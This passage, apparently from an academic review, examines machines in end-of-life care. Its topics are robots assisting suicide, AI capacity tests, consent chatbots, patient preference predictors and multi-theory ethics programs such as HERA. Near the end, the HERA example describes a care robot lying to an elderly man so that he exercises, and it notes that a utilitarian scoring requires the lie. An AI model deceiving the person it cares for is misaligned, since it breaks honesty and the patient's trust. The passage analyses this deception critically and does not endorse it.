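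The objection that this view loses benefits is harder to answer. In Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa also points out that machines that stop whenever a moral question arises would not really be autonomous and would lose much of their appeal, and Ben Byford worries that a machine with only safety features will fail to act in ambiguous situations. The Andersons accept this loss, writing in 2009 that machines should keep to areas of moral consensus even if some people would like to use them more widely. A patient who meets every legal condition for assisted dying but can't find a willing doctor would gain nothing from their policy, while Ryan Tonkens's robot would help her.

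She would be no worse off than if nobody had invented the robot, which makes the loss easier to defend than a wrongful death. That defence fails if the robot has replaced a person who could have helped. In their part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons argue that care robots are needed because there are too few people to do the work. A care home that buys robots because it can't find nurses may have nobody to handle the disputed cases.

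## The view that machines may carry out what the law has settled

A machine's instructions could come from the law instead of from professional consensus. Doctors may never agree about euthanasia, but a parliament can still decide by vote who may have help to die. A programmer could then turn the law's conditions into a checklist, and a machine could check each patient against it.

The 84-year-old woman with heart failure who tells her reminder robot that she would like help to die would get a different response in England than in Queensland. Helping her would be a crime in England, so a robot that followed the law there would pass her request to her care team and go no further. In Queensland, the same robot could explain what the law offers and start checking whether she qualifies. Both responses would follow laws made by a government that voters can remove, rather than the views on euthanasia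 of a software company over which they have no such power.

A machine could also treat patients more evenly. Many doctors would refuse to take part in assisted dying even where it was legal, so two eligible patients with different doctors could get different answers. We would not let a clerk refuse to pay a pension because he disapproved of it, but a doctor can fairly reply that helping someone to die is a very different act, which is why laws let doctors refuse. A machine has no conscience to protect, so it might give patients what the law allows without making anyone act against their convictions.

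### Robots for patients who cannot find a willing doctor

Ryan Tonkens develops this idea in a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection. Tonkens argues that if physician-assisted suicide is permissible under well-defined conditions, and robots come to look after old and dying patients, then a robot may help an eligible patient who makes a sound request to die, because such help is sometimes part of that care. Tonkens thinks this would add no moral problem beyond those that care robots and human-assisted suicide already raise.

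The robot would explain the patient's diagnosis, prognosis and options, judge whether she is competent and understands them, contact her next of kin and prescribe the drug, which she would take herself. Tonkens was speculating in 2015, but today's language models can hold conversations of this kind.

Patients who cannot find a willing doctor would benefit most. Ronald Dworkin, John Rawls and other philosophers argued in 1997 that the state should not forbid doctors to help certain patients die, but that such patients have "only a right to the help of a willing doctor". That right does little for a patient when every nearby doctor refuses. A robot would always be available, and no objecting doctor would have to take part. Tonkens adds that busy or reluctant doctors often take longer to prescribe than the legal waiting period, while a robot would keep to the timetable.

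People would still write the safety rules, give second opinions and be there if the robot malfunctioned. Oregon's law requires more than one doctor to confirm the diagnosis and the patient's state of mind, and other people to witness her written request. Tonkens suggests that the robot could be one of the doctors and one of the witnesses, which would leave people in both roles too. But Tonkens also thinks that a sufficiently advanced robot could manage the whole process without direct help from medical staff. The human roles are therefore a precaution, and a hospital could drop them to save money without contradicting the argument.

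Laws on assisted dying usually permit willing doctors to help but don't guarantee help to every eligible patient. Some legislators may have voted for them partly because a doctor with doubts could always refuse. A machine that never refused would change what those legislators had agreed to. A parliament could still allow such a machine, but hospitals shouldn't infer that permission from a law about doctors.

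Tonkens assumes that doctors who refuse on grounds of conscience think no patient should qualify, and that their refusal has nothing to do with the particular patient. If that were always true, using a robot would remove only a moral veto. But a doctor may also refuse because she suspects that this patient would change his mind if his depression lifted. If a robot took over whenever a doctor declined, it would bypass that doubt along with the moral objections, unless somebody asked the doctor why she had refused.

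Some people fear that robots would accept more and more patients. Tonkens answers that this could happen only if people chose to reprogram them. This is a good point, and it may even be a reason to prefer the machine. Dutch psychiatric cases rose steeply although the wording of the law stayed the same, whereas a program written in 2005 would have kept to the practice of 2005. But somebody would have had to decide that doctors understood the law correctly in 2005 and misunderstood it in 2024.

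### What a vote leaves undecided

A checklist works well for conditions such as age and residence, but most other conditions need a further decision before a machine can apply them.

| Condition | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Death expected within six months | How likely death must be, and whether to assume that treatment continues |
| Capacity | How much understanding is enough, and whether a fatal choice requires more |
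| Voluntary request | How much influence a family may have |
| Unbearable suffering | Whether to take the patient's word for it |
| No reasonable alternative | How many treatments the patient must have tried |

Even the first condition, which seems purely medical, is open to interpretation. The bill for England and Wales covered people whose death "can reasonably be expected within six months". Lord Wolfson, a barrister and Conservative peer, pointed out that one can reasonably expect rain when the chance is only 30 per cent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026). Suppose a program puts a woman's chance of dying within six months at 40 per cent if she keeps taking her heart medicine and 70 per cent if she stops. If a 30 per cent chance is enough, she qualifies either way. If death must be more likely than not, she qualifies only if the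 forecast assumes she stops taking the medicine, and Wolfson thought the bill was also unclear about whether to count treatment. Better software could make both percentages more accurate, but it could not determine which one to use or how high it must be.

Parliament could fix that with a clearer sentence, and Wolfson proposed one. Moral terms are harder to fix, because legislators may agree on a word only as long as each can read it in their own way. Lord Carlile, another peer, complained that the public expected the bill to be about great suffering, although it did not say so, while some of its supporters defended it as a matter of choice. People with either view can vote for a bill that requires a "voluntary" request from someone with "capacity". But if a man is fairly comfortable and says he has had enough, those who think the law exists to relieve suffering will want to examine his request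 closely, while those who think it exists to respect choice may see no reason to. Whoever applies the law will have to resolve that disagreement, because the vote settled only the wording.

The Dutch doctors in Kim and colleagues' study hardly ever disagreed about whether a patient's suffering was "unbearable", although this seems the vaguest condition. They may have just believed their patients. A machine could do the same, but the condition would then add little to the patient's request. If the machine tested the claim, it would need a standard for how much a person ought to bear. A designer who thinks only extreme suffering can justify a doctor ending a life would set that standard higher than one who thinks the choice belongs to the patient.

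Defenders can point out that courts routinely interpret vague laws. A regulator could publish a definition of each vague term, and every machine would apply the same one. This would be fairer than leaving the definitions to manufacturers, and patients could challenge a published definition in court. But the regulator would have taken a side on each disputed term, so nobody could honestly tell a rejected patient that parliament had settled the matter.

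### An AI test of capacity

In 2026 Philip Nitschke, a doctor who founded the pro-euthanasia group Exit International, argued that AI should replace psychiatrists in judging whether people have the mental capacity to choose to end their lives. Farrant reports in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* that an avatar would talk with the person and then give a verdict. Nitschke complains that psychiatrists bring their own preconceptions, and says he has seen cases where "the same patient, seeing three different psychiatrists, gets four different answers".

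He is exaggerating, but assessors do disagree, especially about patients with mild dementia. The Maudsley researchers agreed well when they used structured interviews, so inconsistent assessments are a reason to improve how psychiatrists work, but not yet to replace them.

Nitschke says early versions of the software work, though nobody has independently validated them. He accepts that it may be biased, and for now he hopes to use it alongside psychiatric assessments. He admits that he has found hardly any psychiatrists who like the idea. Psychiatrists have an interest in keeping the job of assessing patients, but they also know how persuasively a depressed patient can argue for dying. Critics worry that software would classify such a patient's distress as an informed decision. In 2021, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automation, rejected the claim that such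 a system would be neutral. She said that people build it from past data, so it may entrench old biases, and that nobody can see how it produces its results.

Müller's point about data is especially awkward for Nitschke. If engineers trained the avatar on psychiatrists' verdicts, it would learn an average of the judgements he distrusts, whereas training it on verdicts he approved of would teach it his own judgement.

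His proposal also goes well beyond carrying out the law. Nitschke thinks any adult with capacity has a right to a peaceful death, whether ill or not. The Swiss authorities have said his device is incompatible with Swiss law. Under the bill for England and Wales, a patient wrongly found to have capacity would still have needed a terminal illness and the approval of two doctors and a panel. Capacity is the only condition in Nitschke's scheme, so no other check would stop a person whom the avatar wrongly found to have it.

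### Why consistent verdicts may still be wrong

A program could give the same verdict to every patient with the same answers and be wrong about all of them, just as bathroom scales can consistently read two kilos too heavy. Consistency still has some value, because it is fair in one respect and because correcting a mistake in the program once protects every later patient.

Using one program for both assessments also removes the safeguard of a second opinion. Suppose 100 people who lack capacity apply to die, and each of two doctors wrongly passes ten of them. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, only about one person will get past both. A program that wrongly passes ten will pass the same ten the second time. Doctors' mistakes do overlap, since the second doctor often reads the first one's notes, so the number who get past both doctors would be somewhere between one and ten.

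To find out whether a program is accurate, researchers need something reliable to compare it with. If software reports a tumour on a scan, a pathologist can examine the tissue, and if it predicts that a patient will die within six months, researchers can wait and see. No such check exists for capacity. Researchers can compare the program with psychiatrists, as Nitschke hopes to do, but this only measures agreement with the people whose unreliability was the reason for building it. If the avatar and a psychiatrist disagree about whether a woman with anorexia has capacity, no test will show which of them is right.

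Some checks are still possible. A capacity test should pass nearly all healthy adults and fail people with severe dementia. Its verdict shouldn't change when a patient rephrases an answer or speaks with a different accent. A program that failed these checks would be unfit for use, but one that passed might still be wrong about borderline patients, who need the test most. Tonkens suggests trying out robots on actors before they meet real patients. This would show whether a robot follows its protocol, but not whether it judges doubtful cases correctly, because the scriptwriter would have decided which answer counts as correct.

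Following up real patients could test only the program's refusals, because any patients it had wrongly approved would be dead. Some of those it refused might recover from depression and be glad they were refused, which would be evidence that the program had been right.

### The House of Lords debate on banning AI

On 30 January 2026, the House of Lords considered banning all use of AI in assisted dying, during its work on a bill that later ran out of time. Baroness Coffey, a former Conservative minister, had proposed the ban in Amendment 66. As printed in UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, the amendment provided that AI "must not be used to carry out any functions" under the Act.

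Coffey called her amendment blunt and said she wanted a debate. According to Parallel Parliament's record, she feared officials and doctors would come to rely too much on AI and that chatbots would remove the human element from the process. She had once received a ChatGPT response describing her as a director of the Financial Conduct Authority, a post she had never held. Baroness O'Loan, who supported the amendment, added that a chatbot might subtly steer a patient towards dying.

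Most objections concerned the ban's breadth. Baroness Gerada, a GP, said that AI already sat behind surgeries' telephones, patient records and prescribing systems, so under the ban a patient who wanted an assisted death could not even ring her doctor, according to Parallel Parliament. The health minister, Baroness Merron, warned that the amendment could make the bill unworkable because, as AI spread through the health service, separating out the systems used for assisted dying might become impossible. Patients seeking an assisted death might then be left with an older and less safe service, Parallel Parliament reports.

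The Bishop of Hereford wanted to separate diagnostic tools from a future general-purpose intelligence. The tools already read scans at least as well as doctors do, and he did not want to deny them to dying patients. But he thought a decision about assisted dying needed "intelligence, wisdom, and love", and that only people could supply all three, according to Church in Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026).

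The bishop's worry is reasonable, but the limit should not depend on the kind of technology. A general-purpose language model can explain a scan to a patient without deciding anything, while a narrow tool that only scored how voluntary a request was would be much more troubling. Another peer suggested a better limit, that AI could contribute to a decision but a person must make it, and most of the speakers seemed to agree.

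According to Westminster Brief's transcript, Lord Stevens shared some of the fears about AI, including bias and made-up facts, but warned against treating human judgement as a gold standard. He cited a study of 98,000 people in London. Clinicians were right about 74 per cent of the time when predicting whether a patient would live for two weeks, and 83 per cent of the time when predicting whether a patient would live for more than a year. They were right only 32 per cent of the time when predicting survival for weeks or months, the range that includes the six-month limit. Prognosis is also the part of the assessment where researchers can compare a program's answers with what happened, so the case for using AI is strongest there.

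Wolfson was concerned that AI tends to come into use gradually, without anyone having decided to use it. He noted that people normally expect humans to judge capacity, voluntariness and coercion from experience and direct contact with the patient. A doctor might start by letting software write up her consultations, then accept its summary of the patient's mood, and a year later be signing assessments it had drafted. Wolfson asked ministers whether they expected AI to play a part in the process, and whether that would be appropriate.

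The bill's sponsor in the Lords, Lord Falconer, replied that doctors and the panel must make the decisions. He didn't think the bill needed to say so more clearly, because anyone who broke its rules could go to prison for up to five years, and a machine can't be imprisoned. The penalty shows who would be responsible and should make some doctors check more carefully. But a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends would still meet Falconer's requirement.

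Baroness Berridge thought that a shortage of willing doctors might tempt services to use more AI. She saw danger in much the same situation that Tonkens presents as a benefit. In an area where few doctors would take part, a machine might be the only way for an eligible patient to get an assessment, but such an area would also have the fewest experienced people to notice the machine's mistakes.

### Chatbots that seek consent

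Hospitals could automate part of the consent process for ordinary operations with much less risk. In Britain, a surgeon often discusses the options with a patient and then leaves a junior doctor to explain the details and get the form signed. The surgeon remains responsible for making sure the consent is valid. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) asked whether a chatbot could take over the junior doctor's part.

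They imagined a patient called Jane who has decided, with her doctor, to be sterilised. In the weeks before the operation, she uses an app that explains the procedure and its risks and answers her questions. Her doctor receives a transcript, deals with anything the app could not answer, and confirms her consent on the day. The app would not formally assess her capacity, her understanding or whether her choice was voluntary. Junior doctors generally don't either, and a surgeon who had doubts would look into them personally.

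Current practice in obtaining consent could be much better. In one survey cited by Allen and colleagues, nearly 90 per cent of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In another, 57 per cent of Irish surgical interns had never had a senior colleague formally explain the procedure to them. A chatbot could spend more time with the patient than a junior doctor can, and the transcript would show exactly what the patient had been told.

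Allen and colleagues also acknowledged that a chatbot may invent facts, that patients may tap through its explanations without reading them, and that it can't judge its own competence or bear responsibility as a junior doctor can. They still thought that where a surgeon may properly delegate consent to a junior doctor, a chatbot would probably do the job better, and that hospitals might even have a duty to use one if the evidence bore this out. Not every jurisdiction allows such delegation. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled against a surgeon who had left part of the explanation to his assistant, so it would probably not accept an app either.

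The public is a little more doubtful about consent sought by a chatbot than by a junior doctor. In a survey that Allen presented, 80.6 per cent of participants considered consent valid when Consent-GPT had sought it, compared with 95.6 per cent when a junior doctor had.

*Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, but only five tested AI that helped seek consent from people. Three of the trials compared patients who used ChatGPT with patients who went through the usual process.

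| Procedure | Result for the patients who used ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Coronary angiography (2023) | They understood the risks better and were about equally satisfied |
| Vasectomy (2024) | Clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8, against 6.7, and consultations took 7.7 minutes, against 10.6 |
| Knee replacement (2025) | They were less anxious after giving consent and more satisfied with the information |

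The angiography trial is the best evidence that a chatbot can improve understanding. In the vasectomy trial, the scores reflect only what clinicians thought the patients had understood. The review reports lower anxiety and greater satisfaction from the knee trial, but a patient can be calm and satisfied because she has misunderstood what she was told. Dababneh and colleagues also had some concerns about bias in the randomised trials, mainly because patients and staff inevitably knew who was using the chatbot.

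A quiz can overstate how much people have understood. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, a 2025 comparison of video and written consent, found that participants got about 90 per cent of the factual questions right, but only about 35 per cent of participants correctly answered the one question that required an inference. That question may just have been hard, but patients deciding about surgery need to draw inferences too. A more appealing presentation doesn't necessarily improve understanding. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a 2026 trial, found that 87 per cent of people who read plain text passed its quiz, and that adding videos did not raise the pass rate. A chatbot might do better than a video because it can answer questions, but larger trials would have to show that.

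Simpler wording also has a drawback. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study in which a language model made information about liver surgery easier to read, but reviewers rated its account of the risks lower.

Explaining an operation is a good task for a machine because doctors largely agree about what the patient needs to know, and a surgeon can check the transcript. The task becomes harder when the patient says something that casts doubt on her consent. In one of the conversations that Allen and colleagues simulated, Jane says she isn't sure she wants to be sterilised but doesn't want to upset her partner. The chatbot tells her that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner, and perhaps to a doctor or counsellor. This advice is sensible if her partner is only disappointed, but it could be dangerous if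 he is threatening her. A surgeon who reads that line in the transcript should ask to see her alone. If the surgeon checks only that the chatbot covered all the risks, Jane may be sterilised without having freely agreed to it.

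## The view that the patient's own values should decide

Jane's surgeon would see her alone to find out what she wants, regardless of what her partner hopes for. Some researchers think machines should handle moral disagreement similarly. Professionals may never agree on whether privacy matters more than safety, or comfort more than a longer life, but a machine that looks after one person could follow that person's priorities.

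Letting the patient's values decide would settle many disagreements between doctors. Suppose one cardiologist wants to raise the 84-year-old woman's dose of diuretic so that she can breathe more easily, and another doesn't, because she would spend half the day walking to the toilet. They agree about what the drug does but disagree about which life would be better for her. She can judge that better than either of them, so a machine could ask her and pass on her answer.

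### Letting the people affected choose the principle

The computer scientist Vivek Nallur, with Louise Dennis and two other researchers, proposes a general rule of this kind in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*. The machine works out what several ethical principles recommend. If they conflict, it uses the one preferred by the people most directly affected, its "immediate stakeholders", who have stated their preferences. These people can choose different principles for different situations, and they know roughly what to expect from the machine because they made the choice.

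Nallur's example is a telepresence robot, which follows an elderly person around and lets relatives and carers visit by two-way video. Suppose a carer calls while an elderly woman is in her bedroom. A robot following a strict privacy rule would keep its camera off, but one weighing the consequences might turn it on, since she could have fallen. Under Nallur's rule, the robot would check what the woman and her carer had said they wanted. Medical experts and carers told Nallur that measurable facts about a case decide which value should come first, so the woman might ask for the camera to stay off unless she hasn't moved for an hour.

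The rule works well if the stakeholders agree. If the woman wants the camera off and her daughter wants it on, the robot needs a ranking of their preferences, and Nallur offers none. Letting the woman decide because it is her bedroom seems right, but it puts privacy ahead of her daughter's worry about her safety. The rule was supposed to spare the designer that kind of choice. At lunch, the camera would also film friends whom nobody had asked for permission.

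Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, argues for something similar within tighter limits. In his paper with colleagues, he proposes giving robots "limited moral freedom". They would adapt their care to each user's values, but only in situations that designers had chosen in advance, and safety would always come first. An autonomous wheelchair could let an impatient user who values independence take over the steering, but take back control if he was about to hit someone. A surgical robot should not adapt in this way at all, because changing course mid-operation could injure the patient.

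Poulsen reports that a care robot designed to respect individual users' values proved acceptable and usable in a study with 102 participants. That is encouraging, but people can like a robot that is wrong about what matters to them.

Putting safety first is easy to accept in a corridor, because even the impatient user doesn't want to crash. It is much less neutral near the end of life. In the earlier example of the patient who decides to stop eating while a robot feeds her, the designers have to settle what counts as harm before the robot can consult her. If they count starvation as a failure of safety, her values play no part, but otherwise they decide whether she lives.

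### How well relatives know what a patient wants

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't tell a machine her priorities. In many countries a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to make the decision that the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this standard, called substituted judgment, combines the factual question of what the patient would have chosen with the moral claim that doctors should do it. A computer could help only with the factual question.

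Even establishing what a patient would have wanted can be hard. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She had made no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted artificial feeding to continue.

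In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed her wishes with them.

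Whether 68 per cent is a poor result depends on how easy the answers were to guess. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over what their partners would want, and compared the guesses with the partners' own answers. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The last column of the table shows how often they would have been wrong if they had all guessed the most common wish.

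| Decision | Most common wish | Partners who guessed wrongly | Errors from guessing the most common wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation after a cardiac arrest | 63.3% wanted it | 27.3% | 36.7% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | 59.1% would accept it | 30.4% | 40.9% |
| Life-prolonging treatment when recovery of capacity is unlikely | 94.6% would refuse it | 8.4% | 5.4% |

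On the first two decisions, partners knew something about each other's wishes, although the comparison makes them look slightly better than they were because they could answer that they didn't know. On the third, a stranger who assumed that everyone would refuse would have made fewer mistakes than people's spouses did.

Results also vary widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent. In one of the studies it covers, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were much more accurate, so these discussions may help more than Shalowitz and colleagues found.

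### Predicting a patient's choice from other patients, or from her own words

A patient preference predictor uses statistics to estimate what treatment a patient would want. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as their age, sex, education, religion and general attitudes. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which wishes. When a patient lost capacity, doctors could enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

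*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical program called CareDecider. A woman arrives at hospital in a coma after a car accident, with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had once told the program that she was strongly religious, and 97 per cent of its strongly religious users wanted life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. Partly for that reason, the program predicts with 94 per cent confidence that she would want doctors to keep her alive.

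Some philosophers object that this is the wrong kind of evidence, even if it leads to the right answer. They think respecting the woman means deciding for reasons she would have recognised as her own, which may not include the opinions of other religious people. She might also belong to the 3 per cent.

Earp and colleagues proposed their personalised predictor to meet this objection. Engineers would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on material by or about one patient, such as her emails, blog posts, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. They could give medical material more weight than her shopping history by repeating the training on it more often. The model would then predict what treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have. In the case of S, it might predict that she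 would want feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if S had left relevant evidence about her wishes, her family and doctors could presumably use it without a predictor, and that if she hadn't, her holiday photographs and shopping lists would be a weak basis for a decision about feeding tubes.

The dilemma is less damaging if the evidence is hard to find. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that cites an email from 1990. In it, a man called John, whose friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to live like that. Relatives are unlikely to search decades of correspondence for such a sentence. Once the model has found it, though, they can read the email and judge for themselves how seriously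 John meant it, so the model's search may be worth more than its prediction.

### What the tests found

Earp and colleagues had not finished building and testing their predictor by April 2026, but other researchers have tested simpler versions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, another used what a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used more detailed information about personal preferences. The models were up to 70.6 per cent accurate, and all three predicted better than the participants' partners did. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier criticised the personalised predictor, helped develop the models.

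Machine learning improved only slightly on a simple guess. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues found in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (2023) that 65.2 per cent of older people in the same national survey wanted resuscitation. If the split was similar among the 1,811, a program that answered "yes" for everybody would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, so machine learning added five or six percentage points.

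GPT-4 did about as well on choices between cancer treatments. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in factors such as expected survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with about 70 per cent accuracy, where chance would give 50 per cent. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53 per cent. Cheng and colleagues have since cautioned that such results come from patients with similar preferences, so they don't show that a model can tell individuals apart.

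*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives more reason for that caution. Giving language models 20 examples of how a person would allocate kidneys between patients hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82 per cent of the time when it had to choose a patient, so the examples clearly contained information that the language models did not use. However, people's views about who should get a kidney may differ from their wishes for themselves.

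The smallest study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), reported the highest score. In it, 15 people trained an agent built on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in conflict. The agent's decisions matched its users' 86.7 per cent of the time, or in 65 of 75 cases if everyone completed all five. But the users had entered their preferences at the start of each round. The study therefore shows that a language model can apply instructions it has just received, which is much easier than working out a patient's wishes from old emails.

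Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 or GPT-4o and would probably do better on all these tests. But no model can recover a wish the patient never formed, and many people have never thought about tube feeding.

### Why a correct prediction is not consent

Even if a predictor of patients' choices were right 95 per cent of the time, a surgeon couldn't use it instead of asking a conscious patient. The surgeon gets permission to operate from the patient's consent, not from knowing what she would choose. Similarly, a man may be certain that his neighbour would lend him her ladder, but he doesn't have her permission until she says yes.

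Asking patients also lets a doctor correct their mistakes. In Switzerland, fewer than 8 per cent of 70-year-olds survive after resuscitation outside a hospital. In the 2023 study by Meier and colleagues, only 9.3 per cent of people chose the right range for this figure, which was up to 25 per cent. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after allowing for age, health and education. A predictor trained on such surveys would reproduce what people wanted before anyone told them the odds.

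According to a BMJ blog, one team trying to build a resuscitation predictor didn't know whether to train it to predict the order in the patient's file or the order the patient would have wanted. The patient's wishes are what matter, but they are often missing from the data, and the order on file, though easy to check, may record a doctor's assumption.

No one can ask an unconscious patient, so a prediction may be some of the best evidence available of what she would want. She could also have authorised its use beforehand, as McElfresh and colleagues' patients do when they sign a form that makes CareDecider their proxy. Such a form has moral weight, just as appointing a daughter as proxy does. But the patient has agreed to a way of making decisions, and may never have considered the treatment the program chooses for her.

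It would be better to use the predictor while the patient can still correct it. McElfresh and colleagues imagined a second program, PrefList, which may run on the same model as CareDecider but uses it only to choose questions. It asks a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission how his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and then a month. His doctors see only his answers. Earp and colleagues (2026) welcome the suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the patient to edit. A biased model could still ask unhelpful questions or suggest answers that a tired patient accepts, but the patient can at least object.

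### Which values, and whose

A patient's values may change as she becomes ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 per cent changed theirs unpredictably. Even a perfect record of what those patients once wanted would mislead their doctors. Defenders of AI predictors reply that human surrogates have the same problem, and that a predictor could at least include material from the last few weeks, during which a distant son may not have spoken to his mother.

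Newer material doesn't help decide which of two sets of values should count. Earp and colleagues (2026) define the predictor's target as what the patient wanted when she was last autonomous. For someone with dementia who now seems content, that definition favours Dworkin's side of his dispute with Dresser about advance directives. Earp and colleagues accept that doctors should also ask about a patient's present attitudes, which may matter in their own right. Somebody then has to weigh those attitudes against the prediction, however accurate it is.

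Patients and relatives may also disagree about who should decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Although 21 liked the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences, a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some patients may want their surrogates to decide, and following their values would then mean listening to their families instead of a predictor. In *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, the pooled estimate was that 54 per cent of patients wanted this, though the uncertainty ranged from 17 to 90 per cent.

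If a predictor and a relative disagree, current accuracy gives little reason to prefer the predictor. Suppose the predictor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70.6 per cent of the time, the relative does so 68 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The predictor is then right about 84 per cent of the time when they agree, but only about 53 per cent when they disagree. The predictor would be more useful for S, whose husband and parents contradict each other. If the husband and parents are equally reliable, their opinions cancel out and the prediction is the only evidence left. In practice, relatives and predictors probably make some of the same mistakes, so their accuracy when they agree should be a little below 84 per cent.

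The average also doesn't show which patients get the wrong predictions. Surrogates in the interviews worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the programs might be biased against minority groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are also less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that ignored ethnicity might wrongly predict that a Black patient would refuse resuscitation, while one that used it might mistake her mistrust of a hospital for a lasting wish for aggressive treatment. Training the model on her own words should help if she left enough of them. Starke and Jox warned that a fine-tuned model might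 still reproduce the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that experiments can resolve, and they are probably right that experiments are needed to show how serious it is.

### Refusing treatment and asking for help to die

A patient's preference has the most authority when she refuses something. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler credit two American cases, Quinlan and Cruzan, with helping to secure the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. If the woman with heart failure refuses her tablets, and someone has checked that she has capacity and understands what will happen, a robot that follows her values should stop pressing her to take them, as her doctors must.

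Her request for help to die is different because somebody else has to act. The two doctors who disagree about giving a patient a lethal drug already know what she wants, so a perfect account of her values would not settle their disagreement. Under Nallur's rule, the robot would probably find that she preferred the principle of autonomy. The doctor who objects could answer that he is also a stakeholder, or that she can't permit him to do wrong by preferring a principle that allows it. Nallur and his co-authors say they would be "extremely wary" of giving machines autonomy over life and death.

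Having a machine give the drug would spare unwilling doctors, but it wouldn't answer the other objections to euthanasia, which don't depend on what the patient wants. Her preference can properly decide whether she uses assisted dying where the law allows it and a doctor is willing. But other people's duties are at issue in deciding whether the law should allow it and whether any doctor must take part.

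Earp and colleagues designed their predictor for cases where no treatment is clearly best and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. They expect doctors and relatives to use it alongside other evidence. Using it to authorise euthanasia would go far beyond that. The Dutch Supreme Court allowed euthanasia for a woman who could no longer decide, but it required a written request made while she still could. A program's calculation from her emails that she was 94 per cent likely to want euthanasia would not have been a request from her.

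## The view that machines should set out the disagreement without settling it

Even an accurate prediction of what a patient wants cannot settle whether her doctor ought to help her die. A machine could still help him by stating the rival views fairly, identifying the facts they depend on, and leaving the decision to him. This approach needs neither a consensus among doctors nor a vote in parliament.

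Suppose the 84-year-old woman with heart failure lives in Queensland, and two doctors are considering her request. A useful briefing would tell them that they agree about treating her low mood and breathlessness first, and that they disagree only if she still wants to die afterwards, because one of them thinks a doctor must never kill. Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that keeping machines away from disputed questions does nothing to stimulate discussion of them. Machines might stimulate that discussion by writing briefings like this one.

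### Programs that apply several theories

In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) argued that robots should be programmed with several philosophical views instead of relying on one. A programmer using their software, HERA, first describes the available actions, what each one causes, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each result is. HERA then evaluates each action by several principles separately.

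The utilitarian principle permits only the action with the best total result. The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The principle of double effect permits harm as a side effect of pursuing something good enough to justify it, but never as the aim or the means.

In one example from Lindner and colleagues, a care robot can't get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. They score his false belief at −1, good health at +5 and poor health at −5. Lying totals +4 and honesty −5, so the utilitarian principle requires the lie. The principle of double effect forbids it because the false belief is the means of getting him to exercise. The Pareto principle permits either choice, since each is better than the other in one respect.

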